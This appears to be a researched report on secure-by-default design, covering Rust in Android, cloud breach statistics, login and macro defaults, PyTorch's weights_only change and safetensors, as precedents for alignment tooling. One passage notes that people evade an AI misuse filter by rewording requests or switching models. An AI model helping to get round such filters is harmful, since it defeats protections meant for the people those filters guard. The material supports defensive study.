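A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. If flaws turn up independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of one has a 95% confidence range of about 0.025 to 5.6 expected events. Over 5 million lines, that is 0.005 to 1.1 per million. The C figure is about 900 times the top of that range, so chance can't explain the gap.

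The figure for C is less reliable. It is historical, and Malwarebytes' *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities* (2022) quotes an earlier version from Google of more than one vulnerability per thousand lines. But Android reported only 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in all of 2019. At 1,000 per million lines, fewer than 250,000 lines of C and C++ would account for all of them, and Android has far more than that. The historical density must include many years of discoveries, or describe the worst components, or both. The fair comparison would be with new C++ that the same team writes and tests today, but Vander Stoep gives no density for that.

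The Rust code is also young. Android had about 1.5 million lines of it in late 2022, so most of today's lines are less than three years old, and people have had little time to find their flaws. Given the two average lifetimes above, people would have found between 40 and 55% of the flaws in two-year-old code.

Even if the true figure for comparable C++ is only 100 per million, a tenth of Google's number, and the top of the Rust range should be two and a half times higher to allow for undiscovered flaws, the gap would still be about 36 to one. "A thousandfold" is too precise for the evidence, but only much larger errors than these would eliminate the difference.

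Differences in reporting probably inflate Rust's count of memory flaws relative to C's. Kobzol warns that raw counts are misleading because programmers treat potential memory flaws differently in the two languages. Rust programmers generally consider a library faulty if any safe call to it could corrupt memory, even when no real program makes that call, whereas C programmers usually blame the program that made the call. Google gave its one Rust flaw a public vulnerability number, CVE-2025-48530, to make sure that the fix got priority, although the flaw never reached a public release.

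Sceptics of Rust have worried most about `unsafe` blocks, which hold about 4% of Android's Rust, or around 200,000 lines. If these were as faulty as Google's historical C code, they would contain about 200 memory flaws, but the team has found only one. Vander Stoep isn't sure why the number is so low, but suggests that keeping dangerous operations in small sections helps, because programmers can reason about them locally and reviewers look harder.

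### What still gets through

CVE-2025-48530 was a buffer overflow in `unsafe` code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library. An attacker could not have exploited it on a phone using Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, which is the part of the system that assigns buffers to programs. Scudo places guard pages, which are stretches of memory that no program may access, around its larger buffers. A write past the end of one of these buffers hits a guard page and crashes the program immediately.

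The crash blocked an attack and also helped the team find the error. Without the guard page, the overflow would have silently corrupted other data. The team's crash reports did not identify the overflow as the cause, which slowed the response. The team has since corrected the reports.

Google's Pixel phones and many others use Scudo, but Google is still working with other manufacturers to make it a requirement. In the meantime, Google issues catalogue entries even for flaws that Scudo would stop, since some phones may lack it. Vander Stoep sees the episode as an argument for layers of defence, and it is a good one, because the language left a small number of errors and a lightweight second mechanism that didn't depend on the first caught the one that appeared. A guardrail around a fine-tuned model could likewise catch harmful behaviour that training failed to remove, particularly if it kept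 a clear record of each intervention.

The compiler and its libraries can also have faults. Much of Rust's standard library relies on `unsafe` code beneath a safe interface. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI scanner to find cases where entirely safe code could trigger memory errors. The faulty library code relied on something it shouldn't have, such as a user-supplied function or the underlying operating system.

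The borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces borrowing rules, has flaws too. In October 2026 a bug report showed that it accepted certain safe programs that read freed memory. Exploiting this takes deliberately hostile code, according to Owen (2026) in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*. In December, Anthropic described asking its model Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe (*Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, 2026). Claude returned dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that exposed an error more than seven years old (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*).

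These discoveries hardly affect the Android figures, because programmers rarely write such code by accident. They matter more to anyone who relies on the compiler to contain a hostile programmer. Safe defaults mostly protect people from their own mistakes, and Rust does this very well even with a flawed checker. Maintainers can also fix the checker once for everyone.

The Linux kernel's first catalogued vulnerability in Rust code came in December 2025, and it could only cause a crash. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, noted that 159 vulnerabilities in the C code were catalogued the same day. This comparison overstates Rust's advantage, since the kernel contained very little Rust. In *CVEs for experimental (rust) code* (2025), Kroah-Hartman himself guessed that there had been so few Rust entries because so little of the Rust code was in use.

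Kroah-Hartman now expects much more from Rust, and in May 2026 he told a conference that it would remove 60% of the kernel's bugs, according to Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*. This is an experienced maintainer's estimate, and it covers more than memory safety. It includes unchecked errors and unreleased locks, as daily.dev's *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!* explains. He and a colleague have also proposed a type, `Untrusted<T>`, that labels data from users or hardware. The compiler would reject kernel code that used this data before validating it. Kroah-Hartman thinks this could prevent about 80% of the kernel's catalogued vulnerabilities, but the kernel has not adopted it yet. Like `SafeHtml`, which marks text that is safe to display, `Untrusted<T>` required someone to state the error precisely enough for a compiler to recognise it.

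### When the safe path is also the faster one

Security measures usually slow developers down. Few of the Python programmers who tried Keyczar got their code working, though the code that worked was mostly secure. At Android, Vander Stoep reports, Rust changes instead needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. Medium and large Rust changes also needed emergency rollbacks about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

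This is probably because the compiler finds errors while the programmer is still working on the code. A memory error in C++ can pass review, reach a test build and delay several other teams before anyone traces it.

Nobody assigned the languages at random, so the team tried to make the two groups similar. It compared changes within the same size class and counted only those by Google's own Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages. This makes it less likely that better engineers alone explain Rust's results, though the team didn't compare each engineer's Rust with their own C++. Changes of the same size can also differ in difficulty. A hundred-line change to an old C++ service that a dozen other programs depend on is probably riskier than a hundred lines in a new Rust component. The team concentrated on new and actively developed code, which only partly solves this problem.

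The trend over time is more persuasive, because an advantage that came from early enthusiasts should have shrunk as ordinary developers took up Rust. In 2024, Vander Stoep and Rebert reported that Rust changes were rolled back less than half as often as C++ changes. A year later, when developers were writing about as much new Rust as new C++, the rate for medium and large Rust changes was about a quarter of the C++ rate. Review times improved most between 2023 and 2024, and the team suspects that its developers were getting better at Rust, so the benefit may come only after a period of learning. Google's charts show no units for rollbacks or review time, so outsiders can't tell how many hours or failed changes the ratios represent.

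Because of these gains, a manager with no interest in security could choose Rust to ship features sooner, whereas someone has to argue for a guardrail that delays every message. To repeat Android's success, a post-training library would need a definition of the unwanted behaviour as exact as "this write falls outside the buffer", which may not exist for alignment. It would also need a program that could check for that behaviour before release, and a safe path that saved developers more work than it added. Without that saving, developers under pressure would have a reason to switch the protection off.

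## How many cloud breaches come from misconfiguration, and do better defaults reduce them?

A misconfiguration is a setting that exposes a system even though its software works as written, such as one that puts customer records on the internet without a password. Rust's protections against memory errors can't prevent this. Misconfigurations are a persistent worry in cloud computing, where companies rent storage and computers from a provider such as Google or Amazon and choose many of the settings themselves. The cloud is a good place to look for evidence that safe defaults reduce harm, because providers can change a default for millions of accounts and count the break-ins before and after.

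### A server that answers anyone

Suppose a pension company wants its chatbot to answer questions about people's savings. It sets up an MCP server, a program that connects AI models to other software through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The company gives the server a key to the accounts database so the chatbot can look up balances. If nobody remembers to require a login, a stranger who finds the server's address can look them up too, without a key, because the server uses its own.

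Wiz, a cloud security company, looked for such servers in the first half of 2026. Its *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) reports unprotected ones in hundreds of the cloud environments that Wiz monitors. Most gave anonymous callers a full list of the server's functions, and over a third returned real data. One disclosed a named person's retirement-account balance. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker with millions of tickets, and to passwords written into the tickets or the surrounding code.

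The chatbot works just as well without the login, so its owner, like the clerk who forgot to bar a temporary worker from the payroll file, is unlikely to notice the mistake.

### A forecast that became a statistic

Security companies often say that 95% or 99% of cloud security failures are the customer's fault. Both figures are forecasts by the research firm Gartner. In 2015, Gartner predicted 95% through 2020, and by 2019 it was predicting 99% through 2025. It presented these figures as planning assumptions for its clients and did not get them by counting incidents.

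The forecast also covered much more than misconfiguration. Under the usual division of duties between provider and customer, a customer who reuses a password or leaves an application unpatched is also at fault. Owners of Windows XP who never found the firewall setting were at fault in the same sense. The forecast may well have come true by this definition of fault, but it can't be used to estimate how many failures a better default could have prevented.

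### What the current figures count

Twice a year, Google publishes figures for the previous half-year on how attackers first got into its customers' cloud systems. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons H2 2025 Report* (2025) attributes 47.1% of incidents in the first half of 2025 to weak or missing credentials, such as easily guessed passwords, and 29.4% to misconfigurations. In the second half, credentials fell to 27.2% and misconfigurations to 21%, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026). Flaws in software that customers had installed, mostly known flaws that they had not yet patched, became the most common way in, at 44.5%.

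Google compares that 44.5% with 2.9% six months earlier, which exaggerates the rise. The earlier figure covered only remote code execution flaws, which let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine. The comparable later figure is 13.6%. The other 30.9% falls under "software vulnerability", a broader category that the earlier report didn't have. The earlier report's named categories account for all but about 6% of incidents, so the share of incidents caused by software flaws must still have risen a lot, unless Google previously counted unpatched applications under another category. If that category was misconfiguration, part of the reported fall in misconfiguration is due to relabeling.

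The same Google report has figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, whose investigators work on all the major clouds. In Mandiant's cases from the second half of 2025, misconfiguration accounted for 7% and software flaws for 2%. In 83%, attackers got in by abusing someone's identity, for example with stolen credentials or a phone call to a help desk.

Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* (2026) attributes roughly 80% of the publicly documented 2025 cloud intrusions it covers to familiar weaknesses. Expert Insights' *80% of Cloud Breaches Traced to Vulnerabilities, Secrets, and Misconfigurations* (2026) breaks that figure down into 40% software flaws, 21% exposed secrets, such as passwords left in public code, and 19% misconfigurations.

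The telecoms company Verizon compiles the largest collection of breach data, covering more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) lists software flaws as the most common way attackers got in, at 31%, with abused credentials at 13%.

| Source | What it covers | Misconfiguration | Software flaws | Credentials or secrets |
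|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud customers, July to December 2025 | 21% | 44.5% | 27.2% (weak or missing) |
| Mandiant, in the same report | Investigations on all major clouds, July to December 2025 | 7% | 2% | 21% (stolen) |
| Wiz, in Expert Insights | Public cloud intrusions, 2025 | 19% | 40% | 21% (exposed) |
| Verizon | Breaches of all kinds, November 2024 to October 2025 | left out | 31% | 13% (abused) |

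Much of the disagreement arises because each company sees different incidents. Google sees automated attacks on its customers' rented machines, many by attackers who want computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Organisations usually call Mandiant when something serious has happened, and many of its cases involve online services such as Salesforce, where the customer has no server to patch. Wiz relied on incidents that became public. Verizon's figures include incidents outside the cloud.

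Verizon's ranking also leaves out misconfiguration by design, because the 19,905 breaches it covers exclude those that began with an employee's error or misuse. If a clinic leaves patient files in a public folder, Verizon counts the breach as an error, and there is no break-in to classify. Becker's Hospital Review's *Staff mistakes plague healthcare cybersecurity* lists misconfiguration among the most common errors in Verizon's healthcare cases, along with sending data to the wrong person and losing devices. So the 31% can't show that software flaws cause more breaches than misconfiguration does.

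Other cases could be classified in two ways. In some of Mandiant's misconfiguration cases, attackers got in with credentials they had found in a badly configured code repository, and another analyst could reasonably have counted those under stolen credentials. The safest conclusion is that misconfiguration explains between about 7% and 20% of recent cloud break-ins, depending on whose cases one counts. That is far below 99%, but it is still a large number of incidents for a problem that a setting can prevent.

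### Did Google's defaults cause the fall?

Google Cloud says the shift towards software flaws is "potentially due to Google's secure-by-default strategy and enhanced credential protections". If so, safer settings blocked the easy attacks and forced attackers to find harder ones.

As with Android's memory errors, the percentages can't establish that without the counts. Suppose Google recorded 1,000 incidents in the first half of 2025, of which 294 were misconfigurations. If it recorded 1,400 in the second half, and 294 were again misconfigurations, the share would be 21%. In general, a constant number produces the reported fall if the total grows by

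29.4 / 21 = 1.4

or 40%. Wiz found exactly this pattern in another category. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its count of significant incidents rose by 60%. Attacks on internet-facing appliances dropped from 30% of the total to 17%, although their number was fairly constant. Verizon's figures for errors go a step further. Their share fell from 12% of breaches in the 2025 edition to 8% in the 2026 edition, but the number of breaches rose from about 12,200 to over 22,000. That works out at roughly 1,460 breaches through error in the first year and 1,760 in the second.

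Google doesn't publish its incident totals, but its percentages limit what they could be. The smallest total that fits all the shares for the first half of 2025 is 34 incidents, 10 of them misconfigurations. For the second half, it is 81, with 17 misconfigurations. Larger totals also fit, so the real numbers may be higher. If the smallest totals are correct, misconfiguration incidents rose from 10 to 17 while their share fell. The samples would also be so small that chance alone would produce a gap this wide in the misconfiguration share about a third of the time. The fall would normally count as statistically significant only if each period had roughly four times as many incidents. The rise in software flaws is too large for chance to explain, even in samples this small.

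Nobody outside Google can tell whether Google's misconfiguration incidents rose or fell in number. Wiz's totals suggest a fall. Its figure for the first half of 2026 was 60% above the previous half-year's and nearly double that of the first half of 2025, so its total grew by at most 25% between the two halves of 2025. If Google's incidents had grown at that rate, the number of misconfigurations would have fallen by about a tenth. But Wiz counts the incidents it chose to highlight to its customers, and Google's may have grown much faster.

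Even a real fall could have a cause other than better defaults. In early December 2025, researchers disclosed a serious flaw called React2Shell in a popular tool for building websites. Within about 48 hours, attackers were using it to install cryptocurrency miners. Attackers who had been guessing passwords would have had good reason to switch to React2Shell whatever Google's defaults were. Google describes the attackers as "driven toward more sophisticated and costly vectors", but a page earlier it calls the same paths "faster, more automated". Safe defaults may have pushed attackers towards the new paths if those paths take more effort, but if they are faster, attackers may have switched because the work got easier.

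Verizon's data at least partly support the second explanation. Software flaws also overtook credentials among the organisations it covered, most of which are unaffected by Google's default settings, so something more general must have been happening. In Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), Anton Chuvakin, a security specialist at Google, wrote that some readers would attribute the shift to AI finding more flaws, but that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct".

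Verizon's figures on how quickly companies' outside suppliers fix weaknesses in their cloud accounts are a better argument for defaults. Half the problems with missing or badly set up two-factor authentication were fixed within a month, but only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of theirs. For weak passwords and wrongly set permissions, it took almost eight months to fix half. Customers who take that long to fix a known fault will not reliably find and switch on an optional protection. Finding out what happens when the provider switches it on for them requires looking at cases where a default changed.

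### Google turns on two-step verification

Two-step verification requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a tap on the owner's phone. Google had offered it as an option since 2011, but a Google engineer said in 2018 that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In 2021, Google began switching it on for people who hadn't asked for it. By February 2022, it had enrolled more than 150 million of them and required another 2 million people who ran YouTube channels to use it. Google reported that break-ins to these users' accounts had fallen by half.

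This is stronger evidence than the incident shares, because it concerns how often the protected accounts were compromised. But Google started with accounts that already had a recovery method, such as a backup phone number, and their owners may have been more careful than most. The announcement also had no comparison group, so the figure includes the effect of anything else that changed for those users over the same months. Since Google enrolled people in stages, it could have isolated the effect of the default much better by comparing those already enrolled with similar people still waiting.

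Half the break-ins still happened, and attackers have several ways around a second check. Google Cloud describes how a North Korean group that Google tracks as UNC4899 used two of them in thefts that Mandiant investigated between mid-2024 and early 2025. Both thefts began with a fake offer of freelance work that led an employee to run malicious software. At the first company, which used Google's cloud, the group had valid credentials, but the second check blocked it several times because the real users never accepted the approval requests. The group then discovered that one stolen account could turn the requirement off. It did so, reached the systems it wanted, and turned the requirement back on to avoid notice. It stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

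The second company used Amazon's cloud and had stricter rules. Nobody could register a new device for the second check without approval from a device already registered. The group probably stole session cookies instead, small files a website uses to recognize a user who has already logged in. The group took several million dollars there too.

These were determined thieves with a particular target, and a default that fails against them may still stop the mass password guessing that affects ordinary accounts. But the first theft does show that an escape hatch meant for an administrator is just as useful to someone who has stolen the administrator's account. Wiz investigated a similar intrusion, in which the attacker relaxed a company-wide rule on outside accounts, gave one such account access to a project, and undid both changes within thirty minutes. Google now recommends safe defaults that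 customers can't easily override. An alarm whenever someone overrides one would also help.

Other attackers go after people. In 17% of Mandiant's cases from late 2025, attackers got in through a phone call, often by posing as an employee and persuading the help desk to reset both a password and the second login check. Mandiant's figures don't track the same attackers over time, so we can't tell from them whether this is displacement, meaning that attackers blocked at one point moved to another, or how many of these callers would otherwise have guessed a password.

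### Microsoft's security defaults

Microsoft made a similar change for organisations. From October 2019, every new customer of its business login service started with a package called security defaults. It required users to register for a second login check and blocked older sign-in methods that couldn't support one, though an administrator could switch the package off. In May 2022, Microsoft began extending it to older customers that had never set up such protection themselves, and expected this to cover another 60 million accounts. Microsoft reported that organisations with security defaults suffered 80% fewer compromises than its customers overall.

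That comparison is weaker evidence than Google's, even though its number is larger. The organisations that got the package from the start were new, and most new organisations are probably small, with few forgotten accounts and little that attackers know about, so they might have had fewer break-ins anyway. Organisations also left the protected group if an administrator switched the package off, perhaps because they depended on old equipment that was itself a risk. These differences could explain a good part of the 80%, but probably not all of it, because a second login check makes a stolen password much less useful.

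The later extension to older customers could have settled much of this, because Microsoft could compare each organisation before and after the change. The 80% figure predates that rollout, so it can't measure the rollout's effect.

### Amazon blocks public storage

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. Buckets were private by default long before companies became notorious for leaking data through them, but the default was too easy to override to prevent the leaks. Customers made buckets public by mistake, often because they misunderstood one of several overlapping permission systems.

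In November 2018, Amazon added Block Public Access, a switch that overrides any setting that would make a bucket public, but customers had to turn it on. Since April 2023 it has been on by default for new buckets. Anyone who wants to make one public must switch off the block before granting access, so one careless permission no longer exposes the files. Amazon left existing buckets as they were, including those already public.

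Any effect of the block on exposure is hard to see so far. Datadog, a company that monitors cloud systems, found that the block covered 73% of its customers' buckets in 2023 and 79% in 2024, but about 1.5% of buckets were effectively public in both years. The newly covered buckets would probably have stayed private anyway, and many of the public ones are meant to be public because they hold website images or datasets for download. These figures also count exposed buckets, not breaches. A fair test would follow only new buckets and count those that their owners had opened by accident, which Datadog's figures don't separate from the rest.

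It is equally unclear here whether attackers switched to other methods. The block doesn't stop someone with a valid key. Mandiant worked on a case in late 2025 in which attackers entered through Amazon access keys that had probably leaked in 2022. But stolen keys were already a problem before 2023, so the case doesn't show that the new default led anyone to seek them out.

### Microsoft blocks macros

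Displacement is clearest in the history of Office macros, which are small programs inside Word or Excel documents. For years, criminals emailed documents whose macros installed malicious software. Office displayed a warning with a button to enable the macros, and the document's text urged the reader to press it. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button. Users who needed a macro would have to unblock the file in its properties. The change began to reach users that spring. Microsoft withdrew it in early July after complaints and restored it later that month.

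The email security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros in attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, their use of container files such as disk images rose by nearly 175%, and their use of Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675% from a very low base. Both replacements avoided the new block. Windows marks files that come from the internet, and Office blocked macros in files with that mark. Documents inside a marked disk image didn't carry the mark, and a shortcut file could run a command without involving Office.

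Most of this happened before the block had reached many users, so the block itself can't have caused the whole decline. Microsoft had started disabling an older type of macro in late 2021, and the February announcement gave criminals time to prepare. They seem to have responded to the announcement more than to the block itself. Microsoft then had to respond to their new methods. In November 2022 it fixed the gap that let files inside disk images escape the mark, and within weeks criminals were hiding malicious files in documents for OneNote, its note-taking program.

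Proofpoint's figures cover attackers' methods, not whether fewer people ended up with infected computers. The new default could still have been worthwhile if the methods that replaced macros fooled fewer readers or took more effort to build. But someone judging it by macro attacks alone would see a two-thirds reduction and miss the growth in other methods.

The same caution applies to a default meant to stop people from misusing an AI model. If a provider switches on a filter for one kind of harmful request and it later catches fewer of them, the people making those requests may simply have changed their wording or moved to another model. This is less of a concern when a default connects a guardrail that developers forgot to connect, because they weren't trying to avoid it.

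## What happened when PyTorch changed an unsafe default?

The closest precedent for a safe default in alignment tools comes from PyTorch, the library in which most developers build and run AI models. Until January 2025, its standard function for opening a saved model, `torch.load`, could by default run any code that the file's author had put in the file. PyTorch's developers then reversed the default, which broke many programs. Public discussions show how people repaired them.

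### How a saved model can run code

A trained model is mostly a collection of numbers, called weights, stored in arrays called tensors. PyTorch normally saves them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the dangerous instructions, which import a function named in the file and then call it with inputs from the file.

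Loading a pickle file can run almost any function the file names. In a harmless file, that function might turn a block of bytes back into a tensor, but in a malicious one it could run commands on the computer. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, and have found models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, with code that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control. A developer who loads such a file may not notice the attack, because the model may still work.

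Setting `weights_only=True` makes `torch.load` check each function or type named in a file against a list of permitted ones, called an allowlist. The original list covered simple values such as numbers and text, containers such as lists and dictionaries, and PyTorch's own tensors. If the file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of basing access on permission, applied to functions.

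### From option to default

The `weights_only` option arrived in version 1.13, in late 2022, but it was off by default. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* also introduced an environment variable, a setting outside the program, that could force the safe mode on. For more than two years, developers had to know about the option or the variable to use the safe mode.

In July 2024, version 2.4 added a warning (PyTorch, 2024). The maintainers wanted to warn only users who hadn't set the option, but with a default of `False`, the function could not distinguish an explicit `False` from no setting. PyTorch's *Add warning for weights_only* therefore changed the default to `None`, which still loaded files the unsafe way but triggered the warning.

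The warning also reached people who could do little about it. In a forum thread, *About Whisper open source and "weights_only=False"*, a user of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, asked about a warning that appeared at every installation. A line in Whisper's own code caused it.

In November 2024, Mikayla Gawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, now used the safe mode by default. She mentioned a recent case in which a ByteDance intern had attacked the company's training runs through saved models. The new default reached the stable version, 2.6, on 29 January 2025, and PyTorch (2025) called it an important security improvement that would break compatibility.

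### What broke, and how people repaired it

Files that held only weights still loaded. Files that held a whole model object failed to load, and Gawarecki told their owners to set `weights_only=False`. Files that also contained objects from other libraries, such as numbers stored by the numerical library NumPy, needed extra entries on the allowlist.

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* reproduces the error message, which gives users two options and warns them to take either only if they trust the file's source. They can set `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can let the file run arbitrary code. Or they can keep the safe mode and add the blocked function to the allowlist with a command that the message supplies.

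A common repair in public threads is the first option, setting `weights_only=False`. vviitani-amd, a contributor to Meta's fairseq library, proposed this to keep the code working as before. aiknownc proposed it for Meta's audiocraft, a library for generating sound. The reported failure concerned one family of models, but aiknownc added the setting to every loading call except those in one file that already used `True`. In *Fix torch checkpoint loading*, ahmetozer27 did the same for Bark, a text-to-speech model, after an error message that listed only one NumPy function.

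These contributors had understandable reasons. Setting the option to `False` takes one edit and almost always works, whereas using the allowlist can take several attempts, because a file may fail on a second blocked function after the user permits the first. PyTorch has a tool that lists the blocked functions in advance but misses types that the file builds during loading. The contributors also mostly wanted to open their own project's files, which they had reason to trust. But the edited line will open any file that a later user gives it, including a stranger's altered copy of the model.

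Other projects kept the protection. Transformers' *Add safe_globals to resume training on PyTorch 2.6* permitted a few NumPy objects, and only while the library was loading its own saved training state. DeePMD-kit, which simulates molecules, changed what it saved. It had been storing a learning rate as a NumPy number, and njzjz (2024) proposed making new files safe first and enforcing the safe mode on loading later.

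Nobody seems to have counted how many projects set the option back to `False`. The closest measurement is from Kellas and colleagues, who examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the safe mode blocks. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. This isn't a count of projects that opted out, because a project could have extended the allowlist instead, or switched off the safe mode when its files would have loaded anyway.

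### What the repairs say about escape hatches

PyTorch needed to provide a way around the new default, since some old files cannot load without one. But the least restrictive option, `weights_only=False`, is also the easiest to use, and the error message lists it first. To someone who hasn't read the documentation, it sounds like a request for the rest of the file, while `allow_code_execution=True` would have made clear to both the programmer and a reviewer what the line does.

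The person who turns off the safe mode is often not the one who bears the risk. Kellas and colleagues describe flair, a library for analysing text, whose loading function turns off the safe mode because flair's models need functions that the mode blocks. Someone who calls the loading function never sees this setting. They must rely on scanners, programs that inspect a model file before anyone loads it, but scanners give false alarms. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DITTO* that the scanner Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

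Users can be given a narrower opt-out than turning off the protection entirely. Kellas and colleagues built a tool that analyzes a library's source code to identify which functions its models need. In their test, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. About one in five harmless models still failed to load, so people would still want to turn off the protection, but less often.

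An administrator can set one environment variable to force PyTorch's safe mode, even where a programmer wrote `False`. Another variable restores the old behaviour, but only where the programmer made no choice, so it can't override an explicit `True`.

### Flaws in the safe mode

In April 2025, OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, disclosed that a malicious file could run code even when loaded with `weights_only=True`. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, was critical and affected every version before 2.6.0. Ji'an Zhou, who discovered it, noted that people relied on this setting for protection because PyTorch's documentation presented it as safe.

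Version 2.6.0 had been out for nearly three months, so anyone with the new default already had the fix. The flaw mattered most to careful developers who had turned on the safe mode themselves in an older version. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had done this to fix a vulnerability in vLLM, but according to Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, their repair didn't work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0.

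A second flaw did affect versions where safe mode was the default. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026) explains that a crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code, and that version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and again credits Zhou. PyTorch had documented the limits of safe mode in October 2025, three months before this disclosure, and its current documentation says memory corruption might still be possible.

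When everyone relies on the same default check, one error in it exposes them all, and some will have dropped other precautions because they trusted the check. But the maintainers can also fix the error once for everyone who upgrades. If each project had written its own allowlist, somebody would have had to find and fix the errors in every one.

Software built on PyTorch can push users to adopt the safer default. Hugging Face's Transformers library now requires PyTorch 2.6 or later to open pickle files through `torch.load`. But OSV's *CVE-2026-1839* (2026) describes a remaining gap in Transformers' training code, where one line loaded a file without specifying `weights_only`. The default made that line safe with PyTorch 2.6 or later, but with older versions the safe mode stayed off and the allowlist around the call had no effect. Setting `weights_only=True` explicitly avoids depending on the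 version. Onnxruntime, another widely used project, made this change only in 2026, as *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* shows.

### Safetensors, a format with nothing to run

Hugging Face took a different approach in September 2022 with safetensors, a file format that can't store instructions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that a file contains a short header describing the tensors, followed by the raw numbers. The loader has no function to call, so it doesn't need an allowlist. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that Hugging Face and two partners paid for an outside security audit before making the format the default. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face, and its maintainers are working with the PyTorch team on using it inside PyTorch.

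An automatic tool made most of the early conversions to safetensors. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, followed 1,032 repositories that were older than the format and still active in 2024. Of the 418 updates that added a safetensors file, 95.7% came from Hugging Face's automatic converter, which creates the file and asks the repository's owner to accept it.

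Most owners never responded, though. Of some 43,600 such requests, 83.5% were still open and 13.9% had been accepted. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many requests may have gone to abandoned repositories. Some owners tried the converted file and found that it crashed or performed worse. One developer who defended the format cared more about its faster loading than its security, much as an Android manager might choose Rust to ship features sooner.

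Casey and colleagues found that 98.7% of repositories kept the pickle file beside the new one after conversion. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of all repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues later found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure includes years of older models, so the difference doesn't show a nearly fivefold fall in a year. It does suggest that new models mostly use safer formats while old pickle files remain, as old C++ code does in Android.

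### Code that comes with the model

Safetensors stores only numbers, so a program also needs code that specifies how to use them. The Transformers library includes this code for common model designs. For an unusual design, the model's author can put Python files in the repository, and the user has to set `trust_remote_code=True` to run them. These files can do anything the user's own programs can, whatever format the weights are in.

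In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including those of prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. The safe default therefore suits nearly every model, but people who want one of the exceptions have to give up the protection entirely, because none of the five platforms in the study isolates the code from the rest of the computer. Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 developer discussions and found that many users thought the setting that allows custom code only let the library read a model's description.

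OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) reports that two model files in vLLM hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True`, which overrode the setting and removed its protection even for users who had explicitly chosen `False`. The error lasted from version 0.10.1 until version 0.18.0.

Datasets, Hugging Face's library for loading training data, no longer runs scripts that come with a dataset and has no option to re-enable them. In a support thread, *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, someone advised a user whose program had stopped working to install an older version. Doing so restores the hazard and cuts the user off from later security fixes. An option to run scripts in the new version would have let the user keep getting those fixes.

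### How to change a default in a widely used library

PyTorch's maintainers took most of the steps below. Steps 2, 5 and 6 draw on what other projects did or on what went wrong.

1. Release the safe mode as an option, with a way to force it on across a whole machine, so that early users can find out what breaks.
2. Change what the library saves before changing what it accepts. New files will then work in the safe mode when it becomes the default.
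3. Make "not chosen" a separate value and warn only the people who have left it there. Give maintainers a tool to find the affected lines, as PyTorch did with TorchFix, because a warning alone may reach only their users.
4. Reverse the default in test versions first, then in a stable release, and announce which files will fail.
5. Put the narrowest exception first in the error message, ready to copy. Give the setting that removes all protection a name that describes the danger.
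6. Count how many public projects switch the protection off, before and after the change. If many need the same exception, add it to the allowlist after a review.
7. Document what the safe mode can't prevent. When someone finds a flaw in it, fix it centrally and ask dependent libraries to refuse the old versions.

The procedure relies on failures that people notice, such as a file that will not load, but a default that affects how a model behaves may not cause such a noticeable failure.

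## What does a post-training library do when the developer changes nothing?

When PyTorch reversed its loading default, programs that depended on the old one stopped with an error. In 2025 TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, changed a default that affects how far a model can drift during training. Scripts that relied on the old value still ran, but they trained models with the new one.

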